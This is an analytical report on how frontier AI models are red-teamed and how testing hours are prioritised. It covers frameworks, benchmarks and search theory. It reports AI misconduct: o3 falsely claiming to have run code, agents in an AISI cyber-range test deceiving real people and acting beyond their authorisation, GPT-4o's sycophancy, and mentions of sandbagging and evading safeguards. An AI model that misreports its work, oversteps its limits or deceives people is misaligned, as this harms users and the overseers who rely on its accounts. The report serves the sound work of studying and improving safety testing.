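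Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

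Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a difference between them.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker than the evidence that it was much better at exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

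Anthropic was therefore right about a large jump in exploit writing, but its claim about finding flaws is harder to confirm. A team that gives cyberattack a single risk weight would miss this difference. It would do better to estimate flaw finding and exploit writing separately, because an attacker needs both and a jump in the scarcer ability raises the risk most.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

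Testing a model can also reveal that existing systems are less secure than people assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

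Both companies had cryptography on their lists and test models for this ability before release, partly to give defenders time to act. They have not published what they expected to find or what the search cost, and they are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how surprised they were. Their response suggests that they were considerably surprised. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. They had planned to make the move several years from now. They also reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and began strengthening the safeguards on their internal and commercial models.

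This case probably belongs with Mythos Preview, because the danger was listed but the testers misjudged its size. Here, though, they may have misjudged the harm as well as the model's ability. A team that assumed the codes were sound would have given a low risk weight to the chance that a model good at mathematics could break them. After the discovery, the same ability is much more dangerous.

Two companies made such discoveries separately, so other developers may be able to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A team elsewhere should therefore raise its own estimate for cryptography, even if it has never tested a model from either company.

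### Actions that o3 invented

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often falsely claimed to have taken actions. The model had no tool for running code, but it told users it had run programs to get its answers, and it defended these claims when questioned. Transluce found this through open-ended conversations and used AI investigator agents to search for more examples.

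The three tracked categories in OpenAI's system card for o3 are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of them covers this behaviour, in which a model gives a false account of its own work. A heading such as "honesty" would have covered it in principle, but a test with factual questions would still have missed it, because a model can give the right answer to a sum and lie about how it got there.

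Testers needed no special equipment to encounter the problem. If a behaviour occurs in 5 percent of conversations, a tester who holds 60 varied conversations has a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once. Recognising it is harder, because a claim to have checked an answer with code looks like good work, and the tester has to know that the model could not have run the code.

The harm from one such claim is usually small, but people rely on a model's account of its work when they let it work alone. If a model falsely reports that it tested a program, the program may go untested. OpenAI later measured this behaviour directly, and its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gives rates at which models misrepresented what they had done. By then OpenAI had added the behaviour to the risks it tested for, as it did with excessive flattery after a GPT-4o update in spring 2025.

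### Unauthorised actions in an AISI test

The most serious surprise of summer 2026 came during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which AISI was running with seven models over 122 runs. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems.

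AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The range measured hacking ability, as AISI had planned, but the institute had not expected the agents to turn to real people to complete the exercise. A score for the range would not have revealed this, since it measures how far an agent got, not whom it deceived on the way. AISI discovered the behavior without a separate search. General network monitoring raised the alarm, and staff investigated over the following hours and days, reading the records of the runs.

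The setting contributed to the behaviour. AISI had misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and open internet access made the actions possible. But the faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

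Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes two researchers on the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributes much of it to human decisions, since the testers asked the systems to hack in flawed or permissive environments, and the systems did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it but have not managed to.

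They disagree partly about what would happen in a better test. AISI could find out by repeating the exercise on a simulated internet, with solvable tasks and a clear ban on contacting anyone outside. If the behaviour disappeared, Mitchell's explanation would account for most of it. If agents still broke the ban, the problem would lie mainly in the models. Even then, the testers would need to know whether the agents thought the people they contacted were real, which AISI has not been able to establish for the original runs either.

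A surprise that depends on the test setting can still matter outside it. The public cannot use these models in the tested configuration with the filters off, but AISI warns that agents in internal research, or with other privileged access, may also exceed what they were authorised to do. A team should therefore record the setting with the finding rather than discard the finding because the setting was unusual.

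AISI has since begun to tighten network controls, add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and check that tasks are solvable. It is also auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. It acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough, so its ranking of a risk from the testing itself was out of date.

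### Whether sudden abilities are real

Researchers have argued for years about whether jumps like the one in Mythos Preview are real. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear in large ones. If they are right, testers could not predict these abilities by testing small models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's chance *p* of getting one symbol right improves smoothly with size. If the test counts an answer as correct only when all *L* symbols are right, and the errors are independent, the score is *p*ᴸ. The table uses answers of ten symbols.

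| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests make that rise look even more sudden. On a 100-question test, a model with a 0.6 percent chance of answering each question correctly will score zero more than half the time, and its testers may conclude that it lacks the ability.

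Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to handle longer answers appeared suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first.

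Later work gives reasons to keep worrying about unpredictable abilities, although Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported at the time that the finding could perhaps end that worry. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to rise only after the model's error in predicting its training text had fallen below a certain level, even when measured with smooth scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even under a continuous score.

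Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure that divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical gap between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies it to four example models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The overall gap is 85 points and the typical gap is 10, so the measure is 8.5. That is far below the cut-off, which the survey takes to be 100, even though the last model's score is clearly a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook treatment from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

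AISI's results for Mythos Preview show the scoring effect. On the 32-step range, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22, and the number of complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts. A team that tracked only complete attacks would have seen no successes before April 2026, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average.

The Firefox result probably also combines a scoring effect with a real improvement. Suppose an exploit takes ten independent, equally hard steps. Suppose also that Opus 4.6 succeeded 1 percent of the time and that all 181 of Mythos Preview's successes came from the 250 trials in the system card, a rate of 72 percent. The chance of completing each step would then have risen from 63 to 97 percent. That looks smaller than a rise from 1 to 72 percent, but the failure rate per step would still have fallen from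 37 to 3 percent.

Harder tests with graded steps gave similar results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which divides exploit writing into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically. All the models could trigger the flaws they were given, but most made little progress beyond that. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model tested in the same set-up reached it on any. On a second benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

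These results do not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because each step on ExploitBench is itself pass or fail. They also studied families of models that varied in size, whereas Anthropic may have changed many things between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is still months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, so scoring explains only part of the apparent suddenness.

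The smooth measure helps a testing team only if it exists before the jump. Anyone can count the wrong symbols in an arithmetic answer because the correct answer is known, but an undiscovered software flaw has no known answer to compare with, so someone has to work out the intermediate steps first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Cheng and colleagues had no public exploit benchmark difficult enough for it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in the following weeks.

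The all-or-nothing score is still the better guide to harm, because an attacker may gain little from completing 22 of 32 steps but gains control of the network by completing all 32. A team should count partial steps for early warning and completed attacks to estimate the present danger. If it relies on completed attacks alone, it will tend to raise its estimate only after the model has become dangerous.

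### Why these cases cannot give a frequency

These cases cannot establish that testing often misses large dangers, because people publish surprises more readily than uneventful results. Suppose teams carry out 100 rounds of testing and five produce a surprise. If they publish four of the five surprises but only eight of the other 95 rounds, a reader will see surprises in four of 12 reports, or 33 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

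Published cases can also understate how often models surprise their testers. Some surprises go unnoticed, and AISI might have missed its own if the agents had caused no unusual network traffic. Developers may also keep a finding secret for good reasons, as Anthropic and OpenAI have partly done with cryptography. The number of published cases is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of surprises.

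Surprise also depends on what the testers expected, and they seldom record their expectations beforehand. Anthropic's remark about Opus 4.6 and AISI's doubling times are useful because both came before the results they failed to predict. No such record is public for the cryptographic weaknesses. Without one, people may remember expecting less than they did, which makes the result look more surprising, or may decide that they saw it coming.

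The cases are not independent either. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 come from the same developer and have similar hacking abilities. The runs within the AISI test were also linked, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs had been independent, the true rate in this setting would probably lie between 11 and 35 percent. Since they were not, the uncertainty is larger, and AISI declines to say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

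To estimate how often models surprise their testers, a team would need to record a forecast and a range for every area before every round, then publish all the results, including the unsurprising ones. It could then count how often the result fell outside the range and in which direction. The laboratory trial described earlier did this for one question, and the danger was smaller than the panel had forecast, so a collection of only alarming surprises would have left that trial out.

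## How priority lists are made and what they hide

Every priority list has rules for what it includes. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so they did not cover the false claims that o3 made about its own work. Developers write their own rules, and the European Union has also had a set since July 2025.

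### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms specific to those models' most advanced capabilities. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the EU added a voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators presume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act. The Code covers testing in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts led the drafting of that chapter.

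The Code fixes four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Measure 2.1 also requires the developer to look for other risks by listing possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include damage to mental health and the concentration of power. The developer has to consider outside research, incidents and near misses, and what it has learned from monitoring released models. It then keeps only the systemic risks, which must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The risk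 from the file-deleting model in the earlier invented example might or might not qualify, depending on how many people the developer expects to use the model.

Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour but does not set how much. It applies to each risk that the developer has already identified, so a developer could arguably comply without ever testing outside cyberattack and the other listed areas. If the open-ended testing revealed a different danger, the developer could add it to the list under Measure 2.1.

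The four fixed risks also come with stricter rules for judging the results. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define measurable levels of capability for each, including at least one that the model has not reached. For risks it found itself, the developer may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This is sensible for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, but it leaves the developer more room to decide that the danger is acceptable.

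The experts who chaired the drafting worried that the list would go out of date. They recommended a review about every two years and warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development.

### What developers track

OpenAI's first list had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains that the company wanted the fewest "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The company acknowledged that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for unknown unknowns.

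The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets five criteria for tracking a danger:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach OpenAI's threshold for casualties or economic damage.
- **Net new:** people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
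- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others on a second list of research categories, for which it promised to develop better threat models and tests. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list because outsiders cannot fully study them without classified information. It dropped the separate section on unknown unknowns but still promised to review its categories periodically.

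OpenAI left persuasion off both lists, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. But Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model that remained above medium after safeguards. The company therefore removed the category when its models were one level below the point at which persuasion could have blocked a release, though this does not show that it did so for that reason. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new version's clearer categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others had concerns.

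Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

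The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. For each one, the company works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm, and calls this a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added lower levels in some areas for harm that would be significant but less than severe. It still describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

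The table compares these lists with the EU's.

| Danger | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Biological only | Tracked | Fixed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Absent | Tracked | Fixed |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Fixed |
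| Manipulation | Tracked | Dropped | Absent | Exploratory | Fixed |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of autonomy | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Models acting beyond human control | Tracked | Research only | Tracked | Tracked | Fixed |

Cyberattack and biological weapons appear in every column, but the status of manipulation differs in almost every one. These differences come mostly from the rules for including a risk, since the evidence about manipulation did not change that much in three years.

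In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet European and Californian law, and again included manipulation among the risks it covered. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's four risks and counts harm as severe from more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A danger that might kill 500 people therefore qualifies under this framework but not under the older one. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the company used its thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A revision is coming, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

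The public version of the new framework, which is a summary, has capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign may show up only as a pattern across many accounts. But monitoring detects the harm after it has begun, and relying on it removes manipulation almost entirely from the pre-release testing budget.

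Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The October 2024 version set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research. It listed cyber operations as an area to investigate and left out persuasion because Anthropic thought it was not yet understood well enough. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has long sections on risk reports and their external review. A formal list can also understate what a company tests. For example, Anthropic ran separate cyber tests of Mythos Preview.

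### What the entry rules leave out

Unlike a risk weight, a minimum level of harm ignores probability. Suppose a team tracks only dangers with a harm of at least 50, the figure for cyberattack in the earlier invented example. The team would leave out a danger with a probability of 0.9 and a harm of 40, even though its weight of 36 would be higher than that of any area in that example.

A danger must be measurable to get onto the tracked list, so a danger without a good test is left off and may then not get the money and staff to develop a test. OpenAI's research categories partly address this, since the company has promised to work on measuring them, but they don't help with dangers on neither list. The fifth criterion also excludes harms that are both gradual and reversible, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot.

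Lists also separate dangers that arise in combination. In its first framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were likely to interact. Its second framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also carry out long plans by itself. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to track. A team that tests hacking and autonomy separately could find each one tolerable and miss the danger of the two together.

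In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the broader criticism that testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect what happens when models, users and other software interact. Military red teams began by questioning a plan's assumptions, whereas AI red teams usually receive a finished product. Majumdar et al. want teams to start when a developer first proposes a system and continue until it is retired. They draw on argument and experience in cybersecurity, and do not measure how many problems the present approach misses. The AISI incident is one example that supports them, because a test of a single agent would not have revealed that later agents build on what earlier ones leave online.

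### How much the lists and benchmarks cover

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a typical list of risks omits. It sorts 777 risks from 43 existing classifications into 23 groups. The average classification mentioned 34 percent of the groups, or about eight, and the most comprehensive covered about 70 percent.

Combining lists improves coverage, but by less than it would if each list were random. Three lists that each covered a random 34 percent of the groups would together cover about 71 percent (1 − 0.66³). Real lists overlap more because the people who write them read the same research and worry about the same dangers. The table of developers' frameworks shows this overlap, since adding a third list that includes cyberattack adds no coverage.

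These percentages count every group of risks equally. A list of possible catastrophes may cover eight of the 23 groups and still contain most of the expected harm. But the 23 groups contain only risks that somebody had already written down, so coverage of all existing dangers must be lower.

The available tests cover risks less evenly than the priority lists do. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU Code. More than half of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, all of which bear on loss of control.

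The number of questions is a poor measure of testing effort. AISI's 32-step cyber range is a single exercise, but it can reveal more about an attack than thousands of multiple-choice questions. Developers and institutes also have private tests that the study did not include. The result matters most for a team with three days of access and no tests of its own. If the team relies on public benchmarks, it will learn a lot about hallucination and almost nothing about loss of control, even if it ranks loss of control first.

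### How past finds steer later testing

A priority list can also reinforce its own errors. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues described this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). A police department uses software that predicts crime from past records, and sends more officers to the districts with the highest predictions. Those officers record the crimes they find, which raises the predictions for the same districts, whether or not crime is more common there. A red team could create the same loop by using past finds to decide where to test.

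Suppose testing finds a problem once every ten hours on average in both area A and area B. By chance, the team has found two problems in A and one in B. It now divides its testing hours in proportion to past finds, so A gets two-thirds of the hours.

Since the rates are equal, the next find has a two-thirds chance of coming from A, which would raise A's share to three-quarters. It has a one-third chance of coming from B, which would lower A's share to one-half. The expected share after the next find is

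(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

This holds at every later step. If A has *a* of the *n* finds so far, its expected share after the next one is

(*a*/*n*) × (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *a*/*n*) × *a*/(*n* + 1) = *a*/*n*.

No amount of testing corrects the early accident, and A's expected share stays at two-thirds. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. It is equivalent to drawing a ball at random from an urn with two red balls and one blue, putting it back with another of the same colour, and repeating.

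Two-thirds is an average over many possible histories. In any single history, A's share settles at a level that depends mostly on luck in the first few finds. With this starting point, the chance that A's final share is below *x* is *x*². A therefore has a 75 percent chance of ending up with more than half the hours and a 19 percent chance of more than nine-tenths. After a few hundred finds the share hardly moves, and the team could easily mistake this stability for evidence that A is riskier.

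If the team instead gives all its hours to the area with the most finds, it never tests B again, because A's total can only rise while B's stays at one. This would happen even if B's true rate were ten times A's.

An obvious correction is to count finds per hour of testing. If A's two finds took 20 hours and B's one find took 10, both areas have a rate of 0.1 finds per hour and the team splits its time equally. With a similar aim, Ensign and colleagues give less weight to crimes that officers discover in places they visit often.

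The correction also works when the difference between A and B was luck. Suppose both areas have a true rate of 0.1 problems per hour, but the team found two problems in its first ten hours on A and one in its first ten on B. The apparent rates are 0.2 and 0.1, so the team divides the next 30 hours in that proportion, with 20 for A and ten for B. It can expect to find two more problems in A and one more in B. A would then have four finds in 30 hours, or 0.13 per hour, and B would have two in 20, or 0.10. A's share of the next hours would fall from 67 to 57 percent, and it would approach 50 percent as the hours accumulate.

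But this depends on B continuing to get hours. If the first ten hours on B find nothing, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, B's measured rate per hour is zero. B then gets none of the next hours, so its rate can never rise. If the team instead guaranteed B ten hours in every round, the chance of finding nothing in five more rounds would be 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. Rules for adapting hours to results therefore need a way to keep testing areas that look empty.

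The number of problems found per hour can also mislead when the team is better at testing one area than another. If years of work on cyberattack have given the team tools that find problems twice as fast, cyberattack will show twice the rate of an equally faulty area. The higher rate then seems to justify spending more on cyber tools. To detect this bias, the team could plant known flaws in both areas and compare how quickly its testers find them.

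The police model fits red teaming only partly. A team that keeps testing one area of one model will gradually run out of easy problems, so its finds per hour will fall and other areas will look better. This weakens the loop within a single round, but less so between rounds, because a new model may have new problems and the team may start from its old totals. Ensign and colleagues' work shows how the loop would operate, but nobody has measured how strongly it affects AI testing. The EU Code makes the loop possible because developers must consider past incidents when identifying further risks, and they are more likely to know about incidents in areas they monitor.

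### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update had passed its review.

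OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's review of the update included automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, as well as safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version (an A/B test). Finally, experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour.

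OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff thought the model felt slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the staff's vague impressions and released the update.

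OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had yet produced a test that could delay a release.

The mistake becomes clearer if we ask how much each result should have changed the company's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the bad updates and 20 percent of the good ones. Their unease about an update then triples the odds that it has a problem, raising the probability from 10 to 25 percent.

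A good A/B result is reassuring only if bad updates are less likely than sound ones to get it. Sycophantic updates may be more likely to get it, because users enjoy flattery. If 80 percent of sycophantic updates please the test group, compared with 60 percent of sound ones, a good result further raises the probability that the update is sycophantic, to 31 percent. OpenAI treated the A/B result as evidence against the testers' concern, but it may have weakly supported that concern.

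This reasoning benefits from hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease would be weak evidence of a problem. Even so, before deciding whether to release the update, the company could have asked the uneasy testers for examples and spent a few days measuring whether the new version agreed with false or harmful statements more often than the old one.

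OpenAI has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which should catch a repeat of this problem. Its commitment to give testers' impressions more weight is more useful for the next problem that has no test.

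OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories nine days before it released the updated GPT-4o, but keeping it would probably not have helped. That category rated how convincing a model's writing was compared with a person's, whereas the problem with the update was that the model agreed too readily with its users.

### The case for keeping lists

Fixed lists make it easier to compare developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* can compare twelve companies' policies because they share elements such as capability thresholds. If each company explored whatever seemed interesting, a reader could not tell whether one model was safer than another or its testers had just tested for different things.

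Lists also make it harder for a company to change its standards when a release is due. CSET makes this argument about the EU Code, which lets developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but requires them to define it beforehand. Without such rules, testing can be patchy even for the best-known dangers. CSET cites a report in which fewer than half of the companies under review described substantive tests for large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

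When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, journalists and outside experts could discuss the decision because the old list was public. A company without a list could have stopped the same tests unnoticed. But the list did not prevent the change, and CSET points out that the EU Code requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions.

The strongest reason for making priority lists is that a team relying on past finds would spend few or no hours on severe harms that have never happened. If a type of attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 98 percent. At 1 in 10,000, it is 99.8 percent. Twenty years without an attack is therefore almost no evidence about which rate is correct, even though the higher rate implies ten times the expected harm. OpenAI similarly says it set a high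 severity threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also accepts that some harms may need strong safeguards even though they have never occurred.

Putting a risk area on the priority list helps only if someone can test it. For nuclear weapons, testers lack access to classified information, and more hours from OpenAI's own red team would not make up for that.

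## Dividing the hours before testing begins

A priority list with risk weights does not determine how many hours each area should get. The US Navy had a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had to divide its search time among the parts of the ocean where a submarine might be. Bernard Koopman solved it in a wartime research group and later published the theory (Koopman, 1957). *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) recounts how searchers have since used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine Scorpion in 1968.

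### Koopman's rule

Suppose an area contains a serious problem, and each hour of testing has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The chance that testing has still missed the problem after *t* hours is (1 − 1/200)ᵗ, which is almost exactly exp(−*t*/200). More generally, it is exp(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average number of hours needed to find the problem. The chance of having missed it is 37 percent after *T* hours and 14 percent after 2*T* hours.

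Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the same curve by dividing a ship's path into many short pieces, each with a small independent chance of passing near the target. He calls this assumption conservative but realistic, because navigation errors make even a systematic search partly random. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) compares the two kinds of search when there is just enough effort to cover an area once. A perfect sweep always finds the target, while a random search, which covers some places more than once, finds it 63 percent of the time. Red-teamers also repeat work, for instance when two of them try the same jailbreak.

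If the developer fixes whatever the testers find, an area with risk weight *w* has an expected remaining risk of *w* exp(−*t*/*T*). One more hour reduces that risk by about

(*w*/*T*) exp(−*t*/*T*),

which is the area's marginal return. If the marginal return is higher in one area than in another, the team can reduce the total risk by moving an hour to the first. The best plan therefore has the same marginal return in every area that gets any hours. An area gets none if even its first hour, worth *w*/*T*, would return less than that.

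In this example, five areas have invented weights, *T* is 200 hours in each, and the total budget is 1,000 hours. Since *T* is the same everywhere, marginal returns are equal when the remaining risk is equal. If *r* is the risk left in each area, an area with weight *w* gets 200 ln(*w*/*r*) hours, and the hours add up to 1,000 when *r* is 4.2.

| Area | Risk weight | Hours | Chance of missing a problem | Remaining risk |
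|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 450 | 11% | 4.2 |
| B | 20 | 311 | 21% | 4.2 |
| C | 10 | 172 | 42% | 4.2 |
| D | 5 | 34 | 85% | 4.2 |
| E | 5 | 34 | 85% | 4.2 |

This ranked plan leaves a total risk of 21.1, out of 80 before testing. An equal split of 200 hours per area leaves 29.4.

The Coast Guard's guide compares the best search to lowering a peak until it is level with the ground around it, then lowering the whole plateau. In the example, the team spends the first 139 hours on A, which brings A's remaining risk down to B's 20. It splits the next 277 hours equally between A and B, and the next 416 equally among A, B and C. D and E get no time until the team has worked 832 hours. A team that works in this order has used its time as well as possible whenever it has to stop, which is useful if the developer might cut its access short.

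Koopman also found that a searcher gains nothing by replanning after an unsuccessful search, according to Engler. A submarine is in only one place, so failing to find it in one region raises the probability of every other region by the same proportion. This result does not carry over to red-teaming, because several threat areas can contain dangers at once. A red team can therefore gain by moving hours between areas as results arrive.

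An area's priority depends on its *T* as well as its weight. Suppose the team has good tools for E, so E's *T* is only 50 hours. E's first hour is then worth 5/50, or 0.1, the same as B's first hour, although B has four times the weight. The best plan then gives E 75 hours and D 23.

### When two areas are in the wrong order

Suppose the team has mixed up A and E, so that A's true weight is 5 and E's is 40. The ranked plan gives E 34 hours, which leaves 33.8 of its 40 units of risk. In total, the ranked plan leaves 47.0 units, while the equal split still leaves 29.4. If the chance of a swap is *p*, the ranked plan leaves 21.1 + 25.9*p* on average, so the equal split is better once *p* exceeds about 32 percent.

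Ordinary estimation error would rarely make a swap that likely. If one area's estimated weight is eight times another's, the formula given earlier for two uncertain estimates gives about a 1 percent chance that it is really the smaller risk when both ranges are threefold, and a 15 percent chance when both are tenfold. A stale ranking is more worrying because its ranges describe an earlier model.

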